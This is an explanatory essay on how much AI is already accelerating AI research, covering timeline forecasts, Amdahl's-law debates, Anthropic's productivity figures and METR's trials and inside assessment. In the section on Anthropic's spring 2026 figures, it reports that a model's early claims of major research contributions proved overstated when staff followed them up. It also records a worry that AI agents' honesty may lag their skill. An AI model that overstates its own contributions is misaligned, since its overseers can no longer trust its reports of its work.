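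According to Greenblatt, this argument overlooked the definition of the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher has to do the whole job of the best human researchers, including any part that would otherwise be a bottleneck. By definition, then, it is at least as good as people at all ten activities. Even if it were only as good as people at those ten, and extra copies didn't help, it would still do them 30 times faster, which would raise the limit in Newman's example from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt argued that at that stage only something other than the researchers' own labor could keep progress slow, most obviously the compute available for experiments.

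Newman objected that speed doesn't help when quality matters most. He argued that many fast AIs that choose poor experiments would still need people to choose better ones. Greenblatt agreed that this might be true of some AIs, but replied that an AI that chooses poor experiments is not yet a superhuman researcher. He suggested that Newman's real disagreement was about how long it would take to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher. Greenblatt himself thought the forecast's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, so on balance he expected slower progress than in the forecast.

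Daniel Kokotajlo endorsed Greenblatt's reasons and said the analysis stood, though with great uncertainty. Lifland added that the milestones were meant to cover everything researchers and engineers currently do to make AI better at AI research. He also expected the last of these activities to be automated at about the same time as the rest. A program can test finished code, but a coding project that takes a person months has few intermediate results that can be checked automatically, and its goals are often vague. An AI that can handle such projects has already learned to work without clear feedback, which is most of what makes research judgment difficult.

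This argument is plausible, but Newman later pointed out that a superhuman coder that general would be harder to build, and its developers would have to build it without a superhuman coder to help them.

The definitions also leave out some people the labs depend on. Lifland wanted to treat data collection separately, and according to the supplement, synthetic data will probably ease a shortage of human data. Another commenter listed the technicians who replace failed processors, repair cables and check hardware during large training runs. None of this is a researcher's job, so an AI could meet the definition of a superhuman researcher while a lab still waited for people to do this work. With a fixed supply of hardware, technicians' work may be a small part of the total, but a 250-fold speedup is possible only if the work that isn't sped up is less than 0.4 percent of the original total.

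### All of the work or most of it

In a follow-up post, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once each milestone had been reached. He had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean an AI that does what people with that job title do, while people kept doing the lab's other work. Under the broader definition, people do none of the work, and he agreed that the law then sets no limit. He said he might instead raise his estimate of how long it would take to reach the milestones.

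He still found the highest multipliers hard to believe, though he said his intuition might be wrong. He wanted to know how fast AI was improving at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and whether a lab could go hundreds of times faster with roughly the same computing power, human experts and real-world data. He also asked for a list of everything that goes into producing a new model, because he suspected that much of it was neither thinking about algorithms nor writing code.

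A commenter on the follow-up imagined an AI company with the same computing power as OpenAI but with 300 mediocre researchers, all thinking and coding 100 times slower than normal. The commenter argued that this company would surely fall far behind, so if fewer and slower researchers can cause a huge slowdown, more and faster ones should cause a huge speedup. Under Amdahl's law, that doesn't follow. If half of the work goes 100 times slower, the whole takes about 50 times as long, but if that half goes 100 times faster, the whole is less than twice as fast. The example shows that research labor matters, but not whether something else would limit a company with faster researchers.

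The dispute is therefore about whether a milestone means that AI does all of the work or most of it. The ceilings in the table apply if AI does most of the work, but if it does all of it, only computing power and the difficulty of the problems limit the multiplier. Activities that are hard to automate then delay the milestone instead of capping the speedup.

How much one slow activity would delay the forecast depends mainly on how long people would need to automate it. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher a 15 percent chance of taking no time, and otherwise a median of four years of human-only work. They let the multiplier rise from 5 to 25 during the step, which shortens it to 0.3 years. If one activity kept the multiplier at 5 until the end, the four years of work would take about ten months, a small delay to the forecast. If people would need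 20 years to automate that activity, the step would last four years.

### Partly automated research in the later model

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced the forecast with a new one. *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides AI progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, up to an "automated coder" that can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, it acquires research taste, the ability to set directions, choose experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, it improves itself without people. Faster coding lets a lab implement more experiments, while better taste makes each experiment more useful.

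The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mostly because of how it treats the period before that point. In the old model, an AI halfway to the superhuman coder milestone was also halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the starting speedup and the speedup at the milestone. If AI sped up research 1.1 times in early 2025 and 5 times at the milestone, the speedup at the halfway point would be about 2.3 times. The AI Futures Project decided that this overestimated the speedup from AIs that can do only part of the work, and also found a bug in the calculation. The old model had also ignored diminishing returns to software research. Together these corrections account for about two years of the delay. Slower growth in staff and hardware, updated estimates of current progress, and the inclusion of experiment compute each added about a year.

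The new model also projects less acceleration after full automation. In the old model, each doubling of the multiplier took about 30 percent less time than the one before. In the new model, with Lifland's median estimates and improvements in taste alone, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, though doublings still get faster in 38 percent of simulations.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) based its forecast of the coding stage on the speedup that engineers get from AI. A simplified version uses three estimates from Kokotajlo: AI made coding twice as fast at the time, the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubled every five months, and the speedup would reach 20 when coding was fully automated. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so coding would be fully automated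 in May 2028. With a 20-fold speedup, people can spend at most 5 percent as many hours on coding as they did before.

The full model combines the work of people and AI agents and includes an estimate of how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed. If many tasks are only slightly harder than those AI can already do, automation happens almost all at once, but if there is a long tail of very hard tasks, people keep a small share of the work for a long time. The AI Futures Project bases this estimate partly on how fast the speedup is growing today, so the evidence on partial automation now affects the forecast.

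The AI Futures Project's model still settles Newman's question by assumption. In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, which would normally approach 100 percent without ever reaching it. The project lets the curve level off above 100 percent, so that it crosses 100 at some finite level of capability. They reason that otherwise people would always be better at some important coding tasks, which they consider unrealistic. The assumption seems reasonable over a long enough period, but it doesn't establish when AI will be able to do the last tasks.

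Brendan Halstead, who worked on the update, partly accounted for the objection in his own forecast. He noted that real AI research has many more steps and interacting stages than the model, and that some may have to happen one after another. In a quarter of his simulations, he therefore required at least six months between fully automated coding and what the group calls TED-AI, an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He also worried that AI agents' reliability and honesty might improve more slowly than their technical skill and limit the speedup.

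### Where the authors stand now

The forecasts have moved in both directions. With Lifland's estimates, the December 2025 model put the superhuman coder at the end of 2031. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent. In an exchange on Newman's blog, Second Thoughts, they said they had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of that year.

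In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which they calculated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times faster. That would be five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

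Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4 percent. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves less weight because it comes from the few simulations that got November right, and the group could not say with confidence why most had got it wrong. The date moved later when they also required the simulations to match an estimated speedup of 1.2 in May.

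The evidence behind the 1.7 speedup is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. But a speedup of 1.7 is possible even if people still do up to 59 percent of the work. Activities that AI cannot speed up would hardly be noticeable at this speed if they made up 4 percent of the work, yet they would cap the speedup at 25.

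Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research is speeding up but doubts the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI. The AI Futures Project treats this step as one more research milestone. People who expect slower progress usually think outside limits will hold it back, such as the need to collect data in fields other than AI research. Evidence from inside an AI company has little bearing on this, because it concerns only how fast AI is automating AI research. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the matter. In the 2025 discussion, Lifland had defended the step by arguing that an AI with superhuman research skills would quickly learn whatever else it needed. He had also conceded that the supplement didn't justify the step thoroughly, because the authors hadn't gotten around to it.

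## From eight times the code to a faster research pace: Anthropic in spring 2026

Forecasts like AI 2027 depend on how much AI already speeds up the work of an AI company. Anthropic published three figures on this for spring 2026, and they seem to conflict. It reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. In March, it polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with the model as they would have without any AI. But in the model's safety report, *System Card* (2026), Anthropic estimated that AI was less than doubling the pace of its overall progress.

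The three figures measure different things. The 8 counts lines of code, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May 2026, so an engineer's count now includes all the code the engineer directs and approves. The 4 is people's own estimate of their output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

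The third figure is how much AI has sped up the improvement of the company's models. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index of capability and found that its models had recently been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the start date chosen for the recent period. The company interviewed the people responsible for the gains and concluded that they had made the main advances without significant help from AI, though it could not publish the details. It also found that several early claims of major research contributions by the model proved overstated when staff followed them up.

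Anthropic added that the acceleration could only reflect help from older models, since Mythos Preview had not yet contributed to a successor. Ryan Greenblatt called this argument backward in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause a larger one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that by the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration.

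### Where Anthropic sees its own bottlenecks

Anthropic uses Amdahl's law to explain why faster coding does not speed up the whole company equally. Besides the bottleneck in code review, it reports that staff working with strong models now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, and that people still choose among them.

Anthropic's tests show a large difference between carrying out research and directing it. With each new model, the company asks Claude to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The test fixes the goal and the measure of success in advance, so it leaves out deciding what to optimize.

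To test the models' judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour. It showed models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

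Anthropic argues that progress would accelerate even if Claude never learned to set directions, because people could concentrate on that task, which the company estimates is less than a tenth of the work. If setting directions took 5 percent of the original hours and people did nothing else, the maximum speedup would be 20 times. But Anthropic's experience with code review suggests that people will also have new work to do. If reviewing and correcting Claude's output took another 15 percent of the original hours, the maximum speedup would fall to 5 times.

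### Four meanings of "productivity uplift"

Greenblatt's main complaint about the system card was that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "4x" meant. Greenblatt distinguishes four things that people call productivity uplift. METR's example of an engineer who splits the day evenly between documents and pull requests can illustrate all four. AI makes the pull requests five times faster but doesn't speed up the documents, and the engineer still splits the day evenly. In an eight-hour day, the engineer spends four hours on documents and the other four on pull requests that would have taken 20 hours by hand.

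| Meaning | Question it answers | The engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | How many times faster would staff have to work, without AI, to get equally valuable work done? | 2.2 |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times as many similar staff would the company need without AI? | 3.3 |
| Current work acceleration | How many times as long would last week's work have taken without AI? | 3 |
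| Fraction of work done by AI | What share of the work does AI do? | 67 percent |

The current work acceleration is 3 because the day's output would have taken 24 hours without AI. The engineer works 8 of those hours, so AI does two thirds of the work, measured by the hours it would have taken without AI. AI's share of the lines of code could be close to 100 percent. The serial figure equals the gain in value, which is 2.2 by METR's square-root measure.

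The parallel figure assumes that each doubling of staff raises output only 1.6 times, because people have to coordinate and some work has to happen in order. The company would then need 3.3 such engineers to match one who works 2.2 times faster. AI 2027 likewise predicted that a lab would gain more from faster researchers than from more of them.

A fourfold serial labor acceleration would mean that Anthropic gained as much from AI as it would if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt considered this very unlikely. If it were true, Greenblatt's median date for an AI that can fully take over coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away, mostly because the models would have to be much more advanced than they seemed. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess was a serial labor acceleration of about 1.55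 overall and about 1.75 for engineering work alone. Greenblatt also believed that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about it would put the number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

At 1.55, people would still need 65 percent of the old hours for the same output, against 25 percent at 4.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Even a true fourfold acceleration of the staff would not make AI progress four times faster. Researchers also need experiment compute, the computing power on which they test ideas, and AI assistance does not give them more of it. Greenblatt assumes that if staff worked X times faster and also had X times the experiment compute, algorithmic research would go X times faster. A simple formula with this property is:

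research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor is the serial labor acceleration, and compute is measured relative to the lab's current compute. If labor is 4 and compute stays at 1, research on algorithms goes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times faster.

Larger training runs also improve models. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger runs, which faster staff do not speed up:

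progress = 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

That unaccelerated third does not cap progress as it would under Amdahl's law. Amdahl's formula adds up the time each part takes, so leaving a third of the work untouched limits the speedup to 3. Better algorithms and larger training runs improve models at the same time, so the overall pace is the sum of their contributions. If algorithms research sped up tenfold, overall progress would speed up sevenfold.

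To double progress, algorithmic research has to go 2.5 times faster, which takes about a 5.3-times acceleration of serial labor. That figure depends heavily on the labor exponent, and Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Exponent on labor | Progress if staff are 1.55 times faster | Progress if staff are 4 times faster | Acceleration needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
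| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's statement that overall progress had less than doubled is therefore consistent with a fourfold acceleration of its staff, except near the top of Greenblatt's range of exponents. It is consistent with Greenblatt's own guess of 1.55 at every exponent in that range.

Greenblatt did object to another claim in the system card. Anthropic wrote that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40 times. With Greenblatt's constants, staff who worked 40 times faster would make progress more than five times faster, although Greenblatt trusts the formula only up to increases of about 30 times. Anthropic's claim would fit the formula only if the exponent on labor were about 0.25, which is below Greenblatt's range. With that exponent, the observed uplift of 4 times, taken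 at face value, would make progress only about 1.3 times faster.

Part of the gap may come from what the two count as progress. Anthropic wrote that returns to research effort diminish over time. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab that works faster uses up the easy ones sooner, and its lead over a year is smaller than its initial speed suggests. Greenblatt's formula gives the speed at one moment and leaves out this effect. The survey may also mostly record general impressions, so a score of 40 could correspond to a much smaller real acceleration. Greenblatt would have accepted that explanation but wanted Anthropic to give it. According to Greenblatt, the AI Futures Project's model would need an acceleration of about 8.

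### Experiment compute as a second limit

Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of substitution of one between labor and compute. This means faster thinking can make up for scarce compute without limit, though with diminishing returns. If research needs labor and compute in closer to fixed proportions, scarce compute puts a ceiling on progress even when AI does all the human work.

If the weights in Greenblatt's formula stay the same but the elasticity is 0.5, staff who work 4 times faster speed up algorithmic research 1.7 times, and infinitely fast staff speed it up 2.2 times. Counting the third of progress that comes from larger training runs, overall progress could be at most about 1.8 times faster, so faster staff could not double its pace without more compute. With an elasticity of 0.25, overall progress could be at most 1.2 times faster.

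Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from what AI companies bought between 2014 and 2024. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, compute prices and compute budgets at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The price of compute fell steeply relative to wages. Compute can replace labor if companies respond to such a change by shifting their spending strongly toward compute, but the two are complements if companies keep buying them in similar proportions.

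The first version of the calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labor good substitutes. But models were growing, and researchers may have to test ideas on models close to the size of the newest ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore also counted how many near-full-size experiments a company's research compute would pay for. The cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that faster staff achieve nothing without more large experiments.

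The two results cover almost the whole range of possibilities, and the data don't show which is right. The companies' research budgets are mostly guesses, because Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

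Companies also keep buying more compute, so a limit based on today's amount rises over time. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula is enough to make research about 1.6 times faster each year. If compute grew eightfold in two years while staff became 3.5 times faster, algorithmic research would go about five times faster. Anthropic's threshold for concern counts only the speedup caused by AI, which would have just reached twofold.

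More agents can add to the shortage of computing power, because they need it to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the compute for running models as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labor, experiments, training runs and data.

### What eight times the code implies about research

In a July 2026 note, Kwa, whose model of a single coding task appears earlier, tried to replace the self-reports with something Anthropic can count. Kwa asks how much more research a person gets done if they produce 8 times as much code and nothing else speeds up, assuming researchers spent half their time on code before AI.

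If the elasticity between code and other work is one, researchers keep spending half their time on code. They write 8 times as much code in the same hours and do as much other work as before. Their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

Other elasticities change how researchers split their time, and the counted code already reflects that change. Let M be the growth in code output, g the speed of coding relative to before AI and U the overall gain. In the formula for the gain from moving freed time to other work, the share of time spent on code changes by a factor of (g/U)^(σ−1). Code output is speed times hours, so:

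M = g × (g/U)^(σ−1)

Setting M to 8 fixes g and U for each elasticity σ.

| Elasticity σ | Speed of coding, g | Share of time on code with AI | Overall gain, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5 percent | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17 percent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50 percent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83 percent | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95 percent | 3.07 |

The gain barely changes because two effects offset each other. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra code is worth little, so researchers move most of their coding time to other work. Other work rises from 50 to 83 percent of their day, so they do about 1.7 times as much of it, which raises the total. With less time spent coding, they can still produce 8 times as much code only if AI has made coding 23 times faster. With an elasticity of 2, extra code is worth a lot, so researchers spend most of the day on it, but a smaller increase in coding speed explains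 the same amount of code.

This agreement is partly luck. Kwa shows that the gain is least sensitive to the elasticity when code output has grown about 7.4 times (e²). If it had grown 30 times, the same method would give a gain of 3.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5 at an elasticity of 2. The method therefore becomes less informative as code output grows.

Kwa also uses the eightfold increase in code to rule out strictly fixed proportions, the case in which Amdahl's law holds exactly. If coding became instant and researchers put all their time into other work, they could do at most twice as much of it as before, and with fixed proportions they would need at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase would be possible only if they had spent seven eighths of their time coding. Kwa considers elasticities below 0.5 implausible too, because researchers would have to code more than 23 times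 faster and spend less than a sixth of their time doing so.

This elasticity describes something different from the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found for software, so the two need not conflict. Their 0.25 measures how well more incoming code makes up for the human effort needed to turn it into a release, and their model does not let people move their hours between tasks. If 0.25 applied here, Anthropic's researchers would have to code about 270 times faster and spend less than 2 percent of their time on it.

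Kwa's argument also works only if a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. If only a quarter of the new code had real value, useful output would have doubled, and fixed proportions would be possible again.

### How the answer could be below two

AI probably speeds up low-stakes coding more than high-stakes coding. Kwa separates the two and assumes that they complement each other. If low-stakes code took half of coding time before AI and becomes 23 times faster to write, high-stakes code becomes 2.8 times faster, and the overall gain is a factor of 2.5. Under other plausible splits, the gain is between 2.3 and 2.7.

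AI-written code is also wordier. In METR's early-2025 trial, changes made with AI were somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long as those made without it. Kwa takes the middle value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the gain to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more of the increase. Code per person at Anthropic was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 and then 8.0 times that level over the next two quarters, and Kwa does not find the newer models much wordier.

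Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a project's tasks and their dependencies, and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. At Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody had thought the fixes were worth four years of work, so the time saved overstates their value, as with other Cadillac tasks. People may also write more code because AI has made it fun, whereas the formula assumes that they choose their hours to get the most research done.

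Kwa thinks the overall gain would be below 2 only if effects of this kind were very large, and estimates it at about 2.5. Kwa also assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If other work became 1.3 times faster, the gain at an elasticity of one would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Nate Rush, who worked on METR's early-2025 trial, found a twofold gain plausible but thought Kwa drew too much from a single metric. He argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, researchers produce only about 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's simplest formula then gives a gain of about 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55. They therefore disagree mostly about how much of the new code is useful, which Anthropic could check by sampling it.

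All these estimates are consistent with the company's statement that progress had not doubled. By Greenblatt's conversion, a gain of 1.6 makes overall progress about 1.2 times faster, and a gain of 2.83 makes it about 1.5 times faster. Kwa expects a doubling at a gain of about 3.5, below Greenblatt's 5.3, because Kwa's figure covers only research, not the third of progress that comes from larger training runs.

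### How far to trust the self-reports

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and the best evidence is the early-2025 METR trial that Liang tried to explain. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

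The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. METR measured a 19 percent slowdown, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut the time by almost 40 percent. Because the developers had defined their tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look better by choosing different work or splitting it into smaller pieces.

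The developers in the trial believed they had taken 20 percent less time, a speedup of 1.25, but they had taken 19 percent more, a speedup of 0.84. They overestimated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, their estimate of 4 would fall to about 2.7. It would fall to Greenblatt's 1.55 only if they had overestimated by a factor of 2.6. The error may not carry over, because the trial used much weaker tools, fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, and their projects had unusually high standards.

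From August 2025, METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, collecting more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the original trial and 4 percent less for the new recruits, but both margins of error include no change. The new trial also had a different problem, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even when paid. Between 30 and 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it.

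The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks that gain most, and METR believes the results probably understate the speedup. METR calls the results only very weak evidence of how large the speedup is. Several developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to report how long a task had taken.

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but their results depend on the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times faster with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and expected that figure to reach 2.5 by March 2027.

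People probably give higher answers about speed than about value because they count Cadillac tasks, which they take on only because AI has made them quick. METR suspects that employees who answered Anthropic's surveys did the same. Anthropic says its March poll asked about projects people would have worked on regardless, which should exclude such tasks, but respondents may have counted them anyway. If they did, and the ratio in METR's survey applied to them, their fourfold gain in speed would mean 1.9 to 2.7 times as much value, close to Kwa's range.

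METR's survey probably overstates the gains from AI too. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have unusual views on AI. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR recommends asking managers about the value their teams produce, not employees about their own speed.

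Anthropic's earlier surveys are even weaker evidence. Anthropic said its employees had once reported using Claude in 60 percent of their work and being 50 percent more productive. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, which covered the older model Opus 4.6, and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

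Records of people's work rely less on memory, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) gave a language model 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven staff members in January 2026 and asked it how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time people had spent. The comparison covers only tasks for which people chose to use AI, so it resembles Greenblatt's current work acceleration and probably exceeds the serial acceleration.

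In the newest design, everyone gets AI, but the model varies. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

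Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers refused the earlier trial. The pilot also measures human hours directly, and the limit on speedup depends on those hours. They fell by 45 percent between the two models, on a task whose result can be checked by timing it. Because the pilot has no group without AI, it cannot show whether the speedup over working unaided is closer to 1.5 times or 4 times.

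## Measurements inside AI laboratories, August to November 2026

METR's pilot timed people on a single script. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to measure how much faster the whole company was improving its models. It found a rough doubling in scores on well-specified tasks and credited AI with most, but not all, of the increase. The press made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, for example in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

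### What METR could see and publish

From August 12 to October 29, METR staff examined Anthropic from the inside, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also studied Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds it up and its forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted by Mowshowitz. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

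METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge how much human work still slows Anthropic down. Full publication might not have settled the question either, since METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

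### A doubling on benchmarks

The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of a benchmark index from the research group Epoch AI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analysis choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for that lower number: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that progress is about twice as fast, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

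Scores from unreleased models make a large difference. The newer internal models continue the steeper line, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was the same before and after it. Mowshowitz points out that one could make that argument from released models alone. The newer models also help explain why the estimate rose from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

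Benchmarks can understate or overstate AI progress. Many of Anthropic's are nearly saturated, so a better model has little room to score higher. They also consist of tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving faster on these than on research whose results are hard to judge.

### How much of the doubling comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and AI's share of that is about 0.7. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Everything else, including any faster hiring, would account for the remaining 0.2.

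| Basis for the estimate | Total acceleration | With AI's 80 percent only |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Range across other analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |

The last column applies METR's 80 percent to every row. METR calls that number substantially uncertain, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause of the acceleration. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

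METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs were growing in both periods, so they could explain a faster pace only if they had started to grow faster. But a company also uses compute for experiments, and Karthik Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that it has a strong reason to buy more when its researchers become more productive. Counting that extra compute separately, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80 percent.

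Greenblatt's formula from the previous section, which Tadepalli uses, shows how gains from compute can be credited to AI. Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive. With the same compute, their research goes 3^0.55, or about 1.8, times faster. If the company also triples its experiment compute, research goes three times faster. Someone who overlooked the added compute would credit AI with the whole threefold gain, although on a logarithmic scale labor accounts for 55 percent of it and compute for 45 percent. If the 80 percent that METR assigns to AI divides in the same way, AI's share falls to 44 percent.

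METR could reply that AI caused both parts, since Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made it worth buying. That is a fair answer if the question is what would have happened without AI, but it matters less for Amdahl's law, because the two accounts imply very different amounts of human work.

### How much human work the doubling leaves

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become if AI doubled the company's progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. Like Greenblatt, Cotra counts progress from better algorithms separately from progress from larger training runs. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times faster to double total progress, and widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size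 of the speedup is uncertain.

If labor and experiment compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, research speed is proportional to the square root of their product. With compute unchanged, labor then has to grow by the square of the speedup, so making research 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.

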